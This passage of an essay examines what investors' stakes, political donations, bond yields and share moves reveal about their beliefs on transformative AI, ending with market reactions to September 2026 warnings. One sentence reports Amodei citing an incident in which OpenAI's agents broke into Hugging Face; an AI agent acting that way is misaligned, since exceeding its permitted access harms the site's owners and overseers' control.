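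He has nevertheless kept the shares. In an online discussion titled *These investors were Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried*, he summed up his policy as investing in AI and spending the proceeds on AI safety. He gave three reasons: leading AI founders have no trouble raising money, so Anthropic would have existed without him; he gives away more when he is richer; and his gifts are needed more if AI advances quickly, which is also when his shares do best. The last reason describes mission hedging, which Roth Tran recommends to foundations.

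The critics mainly disputed the first reason. One participant argued that Anthropic would have struggled more to get started without Tallinn and Moskovitz, though he later accepted that it could probably have raised a few hundred million dollars elsewhere. Tallinn conceded that having investors who shared the founders' concerns may have helped the company recruit its first staff. If so, money from a venture firm may not have been a full substitute for his.

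Tallinn also conceded that his reasoning looks worse if everyone in his position follows it. If ten rich people who fear AI each assume that the company will find the money anyway, each may be right about their own investment, but the company might start later or smaller if all ten refused. Wei Dai, a cryptographer who turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic, doubts that this argument is strong, because people differ so much that one person's choice is weak evidence of what the others will do. He refused because he didn't want to signal approval of Anthropic's plans, take part in something he thought increased the danger, or become biased in the company's favour.

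Some of Tallinn's later remarks support his critics' case. In April 2026 he told the physicist Steve Hsu that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had once hoped to build up a comfortable lead and then use it to make AI safer. He said the plan failed once OpenAI appeared, followed by Anthropic and xAI. By this account, Anthropic helped make the race closer, though OpenAI had already started it. But Tallinn also cited Anthropic's decision to hold back its Mythos model as the first serious case of a company restraining itself.

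His influence over such decisions seems slight. He turned down a board seat because of a conflict of interest with his work at the Future of Life Institute, and he said he had played no direct part in the Mythos decision. In the same interview, he declined to give a precise chance of catastrophe, but guessed that we would be about 80% doomed if he stopped working on the problem. His 2020 estimate of one in six isn't comparable, because it covered every threat to humanity and assumed nothing about his own work. Still, the new guess shows that he is worried, so a loss of concern can't explain why he keeps the shares.

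Estimates of Tallinn's gains are rough. Äripäev's *Anthropicu IPO kasvatas Jaan Tallinna vara üle 15 miljardi* (2026) put his whole fortune at about €15.5 billion after the listing, and noted that estimates of his Anthropic stake differ by billions. The newspaper's 2024 ranking had put his fortune at €474 million. Anthropic's valuation in the first round is also uncertain. Äripäev's *Jaan Tallinna rahaga AI-firma väärtus kasvas 183 miljardini* (2025) gives it as $623 million, while PitchBook's figure, reported by NDTV Profit, is about $461 million. The offering valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, so the value of a first-round stake has grown 2,400 to 3,300 times before dilution, which Tallinn says was considerable.

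But until November 2026 he could not easily sell. His main grant-making fund gave $16 million in 2022 and $41 million in 2024, though he said about half of his giving goes elsewhere. He admits that his policy "does not work too well" if AI becomes dangerous very soon, and he expects it to become dangerous in "years, not decades". Anthropic's rules may keep large holders from selling until late 2027.

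Moskovitz's record is similar but more generous so far. In 2017 his foundation, Good Ventures, gave OpenAI $30 million to gain a say in its approach to safety. News 24's *Dustin Moskovitz d’Asana est optimiste sur l’IA mais préoccupé par les risques*, a French version of a 2023 CNBC interview, reports that he called AI a big risk and said he spends a lot of time thinking about it. The participants in the discussion with Tallinn said that Holden Karnofsky, who then ran the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, advised Moskovitz to buy into Anthropic. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, so he had a personal stake in the company, even if his advice was sincere.

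Longterm Wiki estimates that Moskovitz owns 0.8–2.5% of Anthropic, which would be worth $12 billion to $38 billion at the offering price, but this estimate is little better than a guess. It also says that he and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved $500 million of the stake to a non-profit vehicle in November 2025. The couple's donations are better documented, and *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife* (Coacci, 2025) puts them at over $4 billion. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gets most of its money from the couple and expected to give away $2 billion in 2026, according to Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. These gifts are stronger evidence of what Moskovitz values than his shares are, because he gets no money back from them. But much of the money goes to global health and animal welfare, so the total doesn't measure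 how much he fears AI.

### The FTX stake and its sale

A year later, Sam Bankman-Fried made a much larger purchase than Tallinn or Moskovitz had. He led the second round, in which his exchange, FTX, bought $500 million of non-voting shares, about 8% of the company at the time. He often spoke about the dangers of AI, but the size of the purchase is weak evidence of how strongly he believed in Anthropic. A jury later convicted him of stealing FTX customers' deposits, and someone who gambles with other people's money risks less than Tallinn did.

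The sale is even weaker evidence of beliefs about AI, because FTX's bankruptcy managers had to raise cash for creditors whatever they thought AI would be worth. In 2024 they sold the shares in two batches for about $1.3 billion. A firm owned by Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi sovereign fund, was the largest buyer in the first batch, and the trading firm Jane Street also took part. If later rounds had reduced the stake from 8% to 2%, it would still have been worth $30 billion at the offering price.

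Within three years, traders and a foreign state had taken over a large stake in Anthropic from a backer who talked about catastrophe. The shares had no votes, so control of the company didn't change, but the transfer shows that a company can't rely on its backers' motives for long when a bankruptcy court can replace the backers.

### Staying out because of risk or price

Refusals to invest are rarely recorded, and Dai's is known only because he wrote about it. It may have cost him a lot of money. A first-round stake of $100,000 would now be worth around $50 million, even if dilution had reduced its share of the company by four-fifths. He couldn't have known that, and most start-ups fail, so the sum he expected to give up was much smaller. His refusal is still better evidence of sincerity than a warning from someone who owns the shares.

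Michael Burry, famous for betting against American mortgages before the crash of 2008, thinks AI stocks are overpriced. Fortune (2025) reports that in December 2025 he repeated his warning of a stock-market bubble. His filing for the previous quarter listed options that would gain if shares in Nvidia or the software company Palantir fell. Headlines put the Palantir position at $912 million, but that was the value of the shares the options covered. Burry said he had paid $9.2 million for the options, about a hundredth as much.

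Like the fund managers who named an AI bubble, he may still expect a great deal from AI. Shares in internet companies collapsed in 2000 even though the internet did change the economy. Fortune (2026) quotes an observer who compares the AI listings with that period, when some companies, such as Amazon, did well and others failed. An investor may also have stayed out because nobody offered her shares or because her fund's rules forbade them, so owning no AI companies is weak evidence that an investor fears them.

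### What buyers of Safe Superintelligence had to believe

Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024. He said that its first product would be a safe superintelligence and that it would sell nothing before then. In September 2024 the company raised $1 billion from a16z, Sequoia and others, reportedly at a valuation of $5 billion, and in 2025 it raised more at a reported valuation of $32 billion. Investors had no revenue to examine and had to rely on their expectations, so their investments seem to be unusually clear evidence of what they believed.

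Suppose an investor buys shares in a company valued at $5 billion. She wants to triple her money on average and expects later share issues to halve her portion of the company. The company would have to be worth $30 billion on average, counting failure as zero. The table shows how likely success must be to reach that average.

| Value of the company if it succeeds | Chance needed at a $5 billion valuation | Chance needed at a $32 billion valuation |
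| --- | --- | --- |
| $300 billion | 10% | 64% |
| $1 trillion | 3% | 19% |
| $2 trillion | 1.5% | 10% |

The first buyers could have thought superintelligence very unlikely, because a 3% chance of a trillion-dollar company was enough to justify investing. Those who bought at a $32 billion valuation needed to be much more confident of success, or to expect success to produce a more valuable company.

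They could also have invested without any opinion about superintelligence. The $5 billion price would have made sense if they saw an even chance that a richer company would soon pay $30 billion for Sutskever and his team, or if they expected other investors to pay more in the next round, as they did within a year. Venture investors also usually buy preferred shares, which entitle them to be repaid before the founders if the company is sold cheaply, so they may recover some of their money even if it fails.

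The purchase also doesn't show what the buyers thought about danger. Someone who feared catastrophe might have invested because the company promised to put safety first. But Andreessen, who thinks that fear is confused, leads a firm that also invested. His partners may have disagreed with him, or they may have invested because of Sutskever's talent and considered the word "safe" harmless.

### xAI after it dropped its public benefit status

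Elon Musk set up xAI in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation, that state's version of the public benefit corporation. xAI gave up the status in May 2024 and announced a $6 billion round later that month, at a valuation of $24 billion. a16z and Sequoia were among the investors. They seem not to have minded that the company had dropped its legal commitment to the public, and may even have preferred it.

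That conclusion holds only if the investors knew about the change. xAI did not announce it, and it became widely known only in August 2025, when CNBC reported it from state records. Investors in a round of this size normally have lawyers read the company's founding documents, so the main buyers probably knew, but smaller ones may not have. Those who knew could have believed that the duty would limit profit, or they could equally have thought it made no difference, because directors have wide freedom under such laws and Musk would decide anyway.

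Investors paying that price needed some confidence that Musk could catch up with OpenAI, which had a long lead, or that someone else would later think he could. The February 2026 merger with SpaceX valued xAI at $250 billion, about ten times its 2024 price before accounting for dilution. But most of SpaceX's AI revenue comes from renting out computers, so an investor who bought because she believed in xAI's models has probably made money from its data centres instead, and her profit doesn't show that her forecast was right.

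a16z and Sequoia bought both companies within four months, and both had already invested in OpenAI. Venture firms used to avoid backing rivals. Ethan Choi of Khosla Ventures, which has invested in OpenAI, told the Los Angeles Times that some firms had "lowered the bar for conflicts" because such companies might not come along again in a lifetime. When a firm owns shares in three competing developers with three different attitudes to safety, one can infer that it expects at least one of them to become very valuable, and not much about which attitude it shares.

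Some investors' published reasons for buying concern how well the company is run and have little to do with superintelligence. The Scottish fund manager Baillie Gifford (2025) said it invested in Anthropic because the company trained models at roughly half its competitors' cost and lost only about 8% of its staff a year.

### How investors' views reach the law

Investors can also use their money to influence AI laws. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it gives no money to candidates. a16z launched it in August 2025, and its main donors include Andreessen, Horowitz and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* puts its funds at $125 million. The super PAC wants a single national framework for AI that would override the stricter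 laws some states have passed.

Leading the Future's advertisements say little about AI and have dealt instead with economic opportunity and immigration. The Los Angeles Times reports that the committee borrowed this method from the cryptocurrency industry, which in 2024 paid for advertisements about whatever mattered to local voters. Voters may therefore help elect an opponent of state AI laws without having heard about AI in the advertisements, although the candidate knows who paid for them.

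Political donations can be an ordinary investment, so they are not necessarily better evidence of conviction than essays, even though they cost more. If the partners of a16z had paid the whole $125 million themselves and kept the usual fifth of their funds' profits, they would get it back once friendlier rules added $625 million to the value of the firm's holdings, or about 0.6% of the $100 billion it manages. A partner might therefore donate only to make money, or out of a sincere belief that regulation leads to deaths.

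Some of a16z's political money goes to causes other than AI. Engadget's *Andreessen Horowitz is the midterm elections' biggest donor* reports that the firm had given at least $115.5 million by the spring of 2026, including $47.5 million to Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's committee. The firm and its founders also gave $12 million to a committee that supports President Trump. In March, Trump appointed Andreessen to his council of advisers on science and technology, where he can argue for his views. Nobody has shown that the donations led to the appointment.

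On the other side, Public First supports candidates who want stricter oversight. According to Scripps News, half of the $80 million it had raised came from Anthropic. The same doubt applies to this money, because Anthropic may want regulation out of fear of what AI could do, or because rules it already meets would burden its competitors. The second motive is roughly what Sacks meant when he accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture".

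NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives the results of the November elections:

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spending | at least $54 million | more than $63 million |
| Candidates for Congress backed | 48 | 17 |
| Elected | 41 (two races still open) | 10 |

Leading the Future's higher success rate mostly reflects its choice of candidates, since many were in safe seats. It lost most of its riskier bets, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. The largest was on Republican senator Darline Graham, who lost in South Carolina even though committees in or close to its network had spent more than $4 million on her.

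Leading the Future's best-known success came in a Democratic primary in June. It spent $8 million against Alex Bores, who had written New York's law on frontier AI, and he lost even though Public First spent $15 million to support him. Local issues may have decided the race, and the side that spent less won. But the spending could affect other politicians more than it affected that one seat. A state legislator considering an AI bill now knows that sponsoring it might bring millions of dollars of advertising against her, and if she drops the idea, election results won't show it. Leading the Future put much of its money into primaries, where it thought it could do more to shape candidates' views on AI, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

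The threat did not work everywhere. Manny Rutinel and Scott Wiener, who wrote AI laws in Colorado and California, both won seats in the House of Representatives with Public First's help. *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, by Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, describes Democrats who won partly by campaigning against data centres and the technology billionaires behind them. In such districts, an investor's support may lose a candidate more votes than the investor's advertisements win. Brockman withdrew a further $25 million in September, but Leading the Future says it will spend again in 2028.

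## What bond yields reveal about investors' expectations

Surveys and well-known purchases cover a few hundred investors at most, while the market for US government bonds includes far more, and its prices change every working day. A bond is a loan that investors can trade. Its yield is the yearly return to someone who buys it at today's price and holds it until the borrower repays, so the yield falls when the price rises. The US Treasury sells ordinary bonds, which pay fixed sums in dollars, and inflation-protected bonds (TIPS), whose payments rise with consumer prices. The yield on TIPS is a fairly good measure of the real interest rate, the return after inflation.

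The price investors will pay for a thirty-year Treasury bond depends on how rich they expect to be when it matures and whether they expect to be alive then. Their hopes for Anthropic's profits have no direct effect on what the bond pays.

### Why both a boom and extinction should raise interest rates

The chance of extinction should affect how much an investor saves, even if it doesn't affect which of two shares she chooses. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that long-term real interest rates should rise if investors expect transformative AI, whether they think it will enrich people or kill them. Someone who expects to be ten times richer in 2045 has little reason to go without things now, so she will save less or borrow more, while someone who expects to be dead by then has no reason to save for that year. If enough people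 expect either outcome, borrowers will have to offer higher rates to attract savings.

A common formula for the real interest rate r is:

r = ρ + δ + γg − ½γ²σ²

The table defines the terms and gives an example in which γ is 2.

| Term | Meaning | Example | Effect on r, in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ρ | Impatience: how much people prefer consuming now to consuming a year later | 1% | +1.00 |
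| δ | Yearly chance of a catastrophe | 0.5% | +0.50 |
| g | Expected yearly growth of consumption per person | 1% | +2.00 |
| σ | Uncertainty about that growth (its standard deviation) | 2% | −0.08 |

The remaining term, γ, is people's aversion to uneven consumption, which Jones calls risk aversion. When γ is 2, a person who consumes twice as much values an extra dollar a quarter as much. The real rate in the example is 3.42%. An extra percentage point of growth would raise it by two points, and removing the yearly 0.5% chance of catastrophe would lower it by half a point.

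Chow and colleagues define aligned transformative AI as AI that makes the world economy grow by more than 30% a year. If γ is 1 and impatience is 1%, growth of 1% gives a real interest rate of 2%, and growth of 30% gives 31%, far above the rate in any rich country.

Uncertainty lowers the real rate, because people who aren't sure how they will fare save more as a precaution. Suppose news about AI raises expected growth in the example from 1% to 2%, but also raises σ from 2% to 10%. The extra growth adds 2 percentage points to the real rate and the extra uncertainty subtracts 1.92, so the rate rises by only 0.08 points even though investors' expectations have changed a great deal.

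A disaster that leaves people poorer while the government keeps paying its debts also lowers the real rate, because people value a safe payment most when they are short of money. In Chen's model of hedging, a leap in AI leaves the typical household with 25% less to spend. If γ is 2, a 1% yearly chance of such a loss would lower the real rate by about 0.8 points, whereas a 1% yearly chance of extinction would raise it by 1 point. Investors who fear AI could therefore push yields up or down, depending on whether they fear extinction or becoming poorer.

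### Whether low rates rule out transformative AI

In a January 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish pointed out that real interest rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or financial markets were badly wrong about it.

If the markets were wrong, someone who knew better could profit. A bond that will pay an inflation-adjusted $100 in thirty years costs about $55 when the real yield is 2% and $41 when it is 3%. An investor who expects the yield to rise could sell the bond short at $55 and buy it back at $41 after the rise. But she might have to wait years for other investors to agree with her. If she expects extinction, she also needs them to agree early enough for her to spend the money. Prices could therefore stay wrong for some time, especially if the mistake is to ignore extinction.

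The argument also holds only if growth and real interest rates move together in practice. Chow and colleagues found that in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, higher real yields on inflation-linked bonds tended to precede faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years. They also collected forecasters' long-run growth expectations for 89 countries and found that these tended to be higher where real rates were higher. Earlier studies, many of which used short-term rates, had found a weak or even negative relationship. That may be because central banks slow the economy for a year or two when they raise rates, which hides the long-run pattern. The new evidence is still limited, since inflation-linked bonds have existed for only a few decades and twenty-year periods that start a year apart overlap almost entirely. In addition, none of these countries has experienced anything like 30%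 growth.

Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". If growth only meant more of the same goods, an extra dollar would soon be worth little to people, but growth also brings new goods. A person who expects to be able to buy twenty more years of healthy life in 2045 has a good reason to save for it, however rich she will be. Chow and colleagues accept that rates might not rise in this case, or if people care only about how much they consume compared with their neighbours. Neither exception applies to extinction, so expecting it would still raise rates.

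People might also compete for wealth before transformative AI arrives. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models an economy in which AI takes over work, and each household's share of the AI labour depends on its wealth when the AI is invented. In the model, this competition raises one-year interest rates to 10–16%, compared with about 3% without it. Actual rates are far below 10%, so either few people expect such competition soon or the model leaves out something important.

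### How yields moved around 30 model releases

Interest rates depend on much besides AI, including government borrowing and central banks. An event study avoids some of these influences by comparing prices shortly before and after each of a set of similar events. Unrelated news may also move prices around any one event, but its effects should roughly cancel out over many events.

Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, used this method to study US bond yields around the release of new AI models. The July 2026 version covers 30 release dates from November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, to December 2025. The models came from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI, the developers most often near the top of a public ranking.

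The economists followed yields from 30 trading days (about six weeks) before each release to 30 trading days after it, then repeated this with 15 days on each side. They included the days before the release because some people learn about a model before the public does. METR, for example, had access to OpenAI's GPT-4.5 a week before its release. Many of the windows overlap, so a day might be the fifth after one release and the tenth before another. The economists treated the change in yields on such a day as the sum of the two releases' effects, and used a regression to estimate a release's typical effect on each day in the window.

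On average, Treasury yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and they were still lower six weeks after the release. A fall of 0.1 percentage points raises the price of a bond that makes a single payment in thirty years by about 3%. Most of the decline began 10 to 15 trading days before the release. Yields on long-term inflation-protected Treasuries (TIPS) also fell, so lower expected inflation can't fully explain the decline.

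Andrews and Farboodi used Metaculus, a website where members of the public forecast events, to test whether the releases that brought better news had larger effects. Users of the site forecast when the first general AI system will be announced. The median forecast moved to an earlier date around the time of 17 releases, which the economists interpreted as good news about AI progress, and to a later date around the time of the other 13.

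With only thirty events, they used tests that remain valid for small samples. The random-date test picks the same number of trading days at random from each year, 5,000 times, and counts how often those days show an equally large movement. The time-shift test keeps the real release dates but shifts the yield record forwards or backwards by up to 199 trading days. This test doesn't assume that developers choose release dates at random, but it had to leave out releases after early July 2025, which makes it less likely to detect a real effect. The table gives the probability of a movement at least as large as the real one if releases had no effect on yields, corrected for testing many bonds at once. Researchers commonly look for a probability below 0.05.

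| Test and window | All 30 releases | 17 with an earlier forecast | 13 with a later forecast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random dates, 15 days each side | 0.039 | 0.007 | 0.976 |
| Random dates, 30 days each side | 0.132 | 0.040 | 0.744 |
| Time shift, 15 days each side | 0.080 | 0.030 | 1.000 |
| Time shift, 30 days each side | 0.150 | 0.120 | 1.000 |

The evidence that yields fell is fairly good in the shorter window and weak in the longer one, where more unrelated news affects yields. It comes almost entirely from the releases with good news. A clear result in one group and an unclear result in another don't prove that the groups differ, so a third test checked whether yields fell most around the releases that brought the forecast forward most. They did in the shorter window, where the rank correlation for ten-year TIPS was 0.61 (1 would be a perfect match) and the corrected probability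 across all the bonds was 0.003. In the longer window, the corrected probability was 0.441, which is no evidence of a link.

Yields hardly changed around the 13 releases where forecasts of AI's arrival moved later, although one would expect bad news about AI to raise yields if good news lowers them. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that these releases weren't really bad news. On another Metaculus question, forecasters' average probability that human-level AI would arrive before 2040 rose by 0.5 percentage points around these releases, compared with 1.3 points around the others. Nearly all of this change came from releases in 2022 and 2023, since by late 2023 the forecast was above 95% and had little room to rise.

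The study's first version, Andrews and Farboodi's *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025), used a different sample and method. It took simple averages over 15 releases from 2023 and 2024, included the Chinese developer DeepSeek, used only the random-date test and didn't separate good news from bad. It reported that yields fell by more than 0.12 percentage points on average, and concluded that recent releases might have made investors more pessimistic about AI's economic effects. The later version concludes only that investors seem to take the possibility of transformative AI seriously.

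The second version also changed some dates. It dated OpenAI's o1 to September 2024, when OpenAI released a preview, rather than December, when the full model came out. The falls in yields are more credible because they also appeared with a longer list of releases and different dates. But the first version found that yields had moved no further around releases than around random dates, only more consistently downward. If bondholders had learned a lot about AI from the releases, unusually large movements would have been more likely.

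### Opposite movements for open and closed models

All the flagship models in the July 2026 sample are closed, meaning the developer does not release the weights, the numbers that determine the model's behaviour. Anyone can download and modify an open-weight model, such as those from DeepSeek or in Meta's Llama series. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026), first released in December 2025, compared 24 closed models with 23 open ones.

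Yields on thirty-year Treasury bonds fell by 0.13–0.18 percentage points around closed releases and rose by 0.11–0.15 points around open ones, over a window from 15 trading days before each release to 15 trading days after. Yields on inflation-protected Treasury bonds (TIPS) moved in the same directions by a little more than half as much. When Björkegren pooled the two kinds of release, the effect was roughly zero. The fall around closed releases and the difference between the two kinds held up best in his checks. In some checks, he could not clearly distinguish the rise around open releases from the normal trend.

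This is evidence against the idea that bondholders were responding to AI progress in general, because forecasts of when general AI will arrive shifted by similar amounts around releases of closed and open models, yet yields moved in opposite directions. Bondholders might care who gains from the technology, since most of the income from a closed model goes to its developer and the developer's suppliers, while an open model is available to everyone. Open models may also encourage ordinary firms to borrow to build their own systems, which would push rates up. Or the two sets of release dates may have coincided with different economic news. Neither the generally lower capability of open models nor the fact that many are Chinese explained the difference.

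The studies disagree about the role of good news. Björkegren found no meaningful difference between releases that brought the AGI forecast forward and those that pushed it back. His sample mixed open and closed models, whose opposite effects could hide such a difference. Among closed models alone, yields seemed to fall more after good news, but the estimate was extremely imprecise. When Andrews and Farboodi added 14 releases by Meta and DeepSeek to their sample, yields still fell around good news, but the falls were less significant. Their finding is therefore mainly about closed models and may not apply to AI progress as a whole.

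### What could have pushed yields down

According to the formula, yields could have fallen because investors expected slower growth, saw less chance of an extreme outcome or became more uncertain about growth.

If slower growth were the only cause and γ were 2, Andrews and Farboodi estimate that the average release would have lowered expected growth by 0.049 percentage points a year. Over 30 releases, that adds up to 1.47 points, more than the 1% growth that Chow and colleagues use as their ordinary case. Some economists think AI could slow growth by replacing workers without making firms much more productive. But for slower growth to explain the whole effect, bondholders would have to believe that better AI would make people poorer each year, unless other news between the releases had raised their expectations again.

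A lower chance of an extreme outcome is also unlikely to be the only cause. The yearly chance would have to fall by 0.098 percentage points with the average release, or 2.93 points in total. Unless the chance rose between releases, bondholders must therefore have started with a yearly chance of at least 2.93%, which comes to about 59% over thirty years. Few bondholders can have thought an extreme outcome that likely before ChatGPT existed. The extreme outcomes include both extinction and a world so rich that nobody needs money. Money would be useless in either case, so bond yields can't show whether investors fear extinction less or have given up hope of abundance.

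A change in the chance of an extreme outcome moves the prices of ordinary Treasury bonds and TIPS by the same proportion. Suppose an ordinary Treasury bond costs $30 and a TIPS bond due on the same day costs $50. If the chance that money will still matter on that day falls by a tenth, the prices drop to $27 and $45, and the first is still 60% of the second. But long-term Treasury bonds became more expensive relative to TIPS around the releases. A lower chance of an extreme outcome therefore can't be the only cause, and expected inflation probably fell as well.

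Growing uncertainty should have lowered interest rates most for distant years, because people want safe savings when they don't know how much they will be able to consume. After ten years, consumption would be up by 10% if AI brings lasting growth of 1%, or by 34% if it brings 3%. After thirty years, it would be up by 35% or 143%. Andrews and Farboodi found that rates for years 11 to 20 fell by about the same amount, which suggests that uncertainty played little part. The calculation assumes, among other things, that AI's effect on growth is unrelated to the chance of an extreme outcome. The economists themselves think this assumption is unlikely to hold.

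Each of these explanations treats the economy as if it were one typical person. In reality, the people who gain from AI may not be the people who buy bonds, and several economists have proposed that AI increases the demand for safe assets:

- AI may shift wealth to people who own shares. Bond buyers who own few shares, or who fear for their wages, would then expect to become poorer and save more, even if the economy as a whole grew faster.
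- Rich people save a larger part of their wealth than others. If AI makes them richer, some of the extra savings will go into bonds.
- Faster growth would bring the US government more tax and make it less likely to default, so its bonds would be safer.

These accounts have the advantage of not requiring bondholders to believe that AI will slow growth. But if gains on AI shares had raised demand for bonds, share prices should have risen around the releases, whereas the S&P 500 and Nvidia's shares mostly followed their usual trends. Those figures would not capture gains in unlisted companies such as OpenAI. The evidence for safer government debt is also weak. The price of insurance against a US default didn't change in any consistent way around the releases. Corporate bond yields also fell around the good-news releases. If only the government had become safer, the gap between corporate and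 Treasury yields should have widened, but it didn't noticeably do so.

Other news remains a serious possible explanation for the changes in yields. The longer windows cover 61 trading days each, or 1,830 in total, in a period of only about 800, so the average day fell into more than two windows and few ordinary days were left for comparison, especially in 2025. Unrelated events also fell close to some releases, such as the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank four days before OpenAI released GPT-4. When Andrews and Farboodi left out each possible set of up to three releases in turn, yields still fell around good news, though the result was sometimes no longer statistically significant. For longer-term bonds, it remained significant after they accounted for economic surprises, stock-market volatility and the tone of news reports. The result also stood out when they drew the comparison dates from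 central bank meetings, technology conferences or official statistics releases. These checks make a coincidence less likely but can't rule it out, because no index captures all the news that bond traders read.

### Why venture investors may believe something else

Both studies measure how bond traders' beliefs changed around releases. A 0.1-point fall in yields doesn't show whether bondholders previously thought transformative AI had a 2% or a 40% chance.

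A small group of believers would also hardly affect the price of Treasury bonds. Suppose investors with a thousandth of all the money in the market expect growth of 30% a year and the rest expect 2%. If the yield reflects an average weighted by money, expected growth is 2.028%. With γ at 2, the believers raise the real rate by less than 0.06 percentage points. Miller's argument implies that the same few people could set the price in a private funding round, but it doesn't apply to Treasuries because they are easy to sell short. A valuation of $1.25 trillion for OpenAI is therefore compatible with bond yields that show no sign of explosive growth.

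Many bondholders also buy for reasons unrelated to forecasts. Omar's pension scheme has promised its members an income that rises with prices until the 2070s, and inflation-protected bonds are the safest way to keep that promise, whatever Omar thinks of AI. Central banks hold Treasury bonds as reserves, and banks hold them partly because regulators require safe assets that are easy to sell. Ruth expects AI to do most office work by 2031, so by the formula she should expect interest rates to rise. She could act on this by selling long-term bonds short. But her investors gave her money to buy young companies, so she doesn't trade bonds and her forecast doesn't affect their price.

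## How share prices reacted to the warnings of September 2026

Share prices, unlike Treasury yields, can show which firms investors expect AI to help or harm. In September 2026, two warnings about AI came within five days. The first was about extinction, and chip shares ended that week slightly higher. The second came with a proposal to slow AI development from people who could carry it out, and chip shares fell 5.9% in a day. These prices reflect the beliefs of people who trade listed shares, mostly fund managers and professional traders, rather than those of the venture investors who held stakes in Anthropic and OpenAI, which were both still private.

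### A resignation and an essay

On Tuesday 8 September, Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced that he had resigned from Anthropic. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us* quotes him as writing that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, publicly agreed with Coxon. Hubinger put the chance that AI will kill all humans within a decade at more than 10%, but said current models don't threaten extinction.

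Coxon had no obvious financial motive. According to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*, he left after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested. He said he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors, but feared it would as competition increased. His post drew more than 125 million views, so most professional investors probably knew about it. He suggested a temporary ban on improving models, but at that point no head of a leading AI company had called for a slowdown in response.

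That changed on Saturday 12 September, when Dario Amodei published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". The Indian Express reports that he cited early signs of AI improving itself and an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. He wanted outside evaluators to have the same access to models as employees, and he wanted exemptions from competition law so that companies could slow down together. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed the same day and promised to admit outside evaluators too. Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Hassabis and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, also supported the proposal.

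President Trump told reporters on Sunday that critics of AI were describing scenarios that "won't happen" and that he wanted to keep America's lead over China, according to Asianet Newsable. He also called the idea that AI could destroy the world a "hoax".

Investors had a day and a half to consider the warnings before Wall Street opened. Hindustan Times' *AI stocks at risk?* reports two forecasts from that weekend. The technology investor Jason Calacanis said AI shares could fall by more than 10% on Monday. The analyst Dan Ives expected some weakness and then a quick rebound.

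### Which shares fell and which rose on 14 September

The Philadelphia semiconductor index, which tracks large chip companies listed in the United States, closed 5.9% lower on Monday, reducing its gain for the year to 57%, according to The Standard's *Wall Street ends down, calls for AI slowdown pummel chipmakers* (2026), a Reuters story. The fall was large but not extraordinary. The index was also down 6% at one point in mid-August, according to an earlier alert linked in 每日经济新闻's *费城半导体指数跌6%，报11114.65点* (2026), a Chinese newspaper's market alert.

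Most of the large chipmakers fell by less than Calacanis had feared. *뉴욕증시, 반도체주 급락...'AI 개발 속도조절론' 영향* (정, 2026) reports closing falls ranging from 3.4% for Nvidia to 7.3% for Marvell. In Tokyo, SoftBank, one of OpenAI's largest shareholders, fell more than 10% (STL.News, *Stock Market Today, Monday, September 14, 2026*, 2026). But security companies rose sharply, with CrowdStrike up nearly 14% (Asianet Newsable, 2026) and two of its competitors up by similar amounts (dpa-AFX, *ROUNDUP/Aktien New York Schluss*, 2026). Software companies also rose (RTTNews, *U.S. Stocks Pare Early Losses But Still Close Mostly Lower*, 2026).

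| Shares | Change on 14 September | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| S&P 500 | −0.5% | The Standard |
| Philadelphia semiconductor index | −5.9% | The Standard |
| Nvidia | −3.4% | The Standard |
| AMD | −4.4% | 정 |
| Broadcom | −4.8% | Asianet Newsable |
| Intel | −5.6% | 정 |
| Marvell | −7.3% | 정 |
| SoftBank (Tokyo) | more than −10% | STL.News |
| US software index | +3.3% | RTTNews |
| Palo Alto Networks and Okta (security) | +12% to +14% | dpa-AFX |
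| CrowdStrike (security) | nearly +14% | Asianet Newsable |

Investors had other worries that day. Saudi Arabia had closed an important oil pipeline after a drone attack, the yield on ten-year Treasury bonds briefly rose above 5% for the first time since 2023, and the US Federal Reserve was about to raise interest rates. RTTNews attributes most of the wider market's move to the oil price. But oil and interest rates affect most companies, and the S&P 500 fell only 0.5%. If chip shares normally move twice as much as the market, these events would explain about one percentage point of their 5.9% fall.

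Some of the rest may have been a reversal of Friday's gains. The computer maker Dell had risen 12% that day after strong results from Oracle, and chip shares had climbed too. Still, Amodei's essay and its endorsements probably caused most of the fall. They were the main AI news of the weekend, and AI-related shares fell in Asia before Wall Street opened.

### After the extinction warning alone

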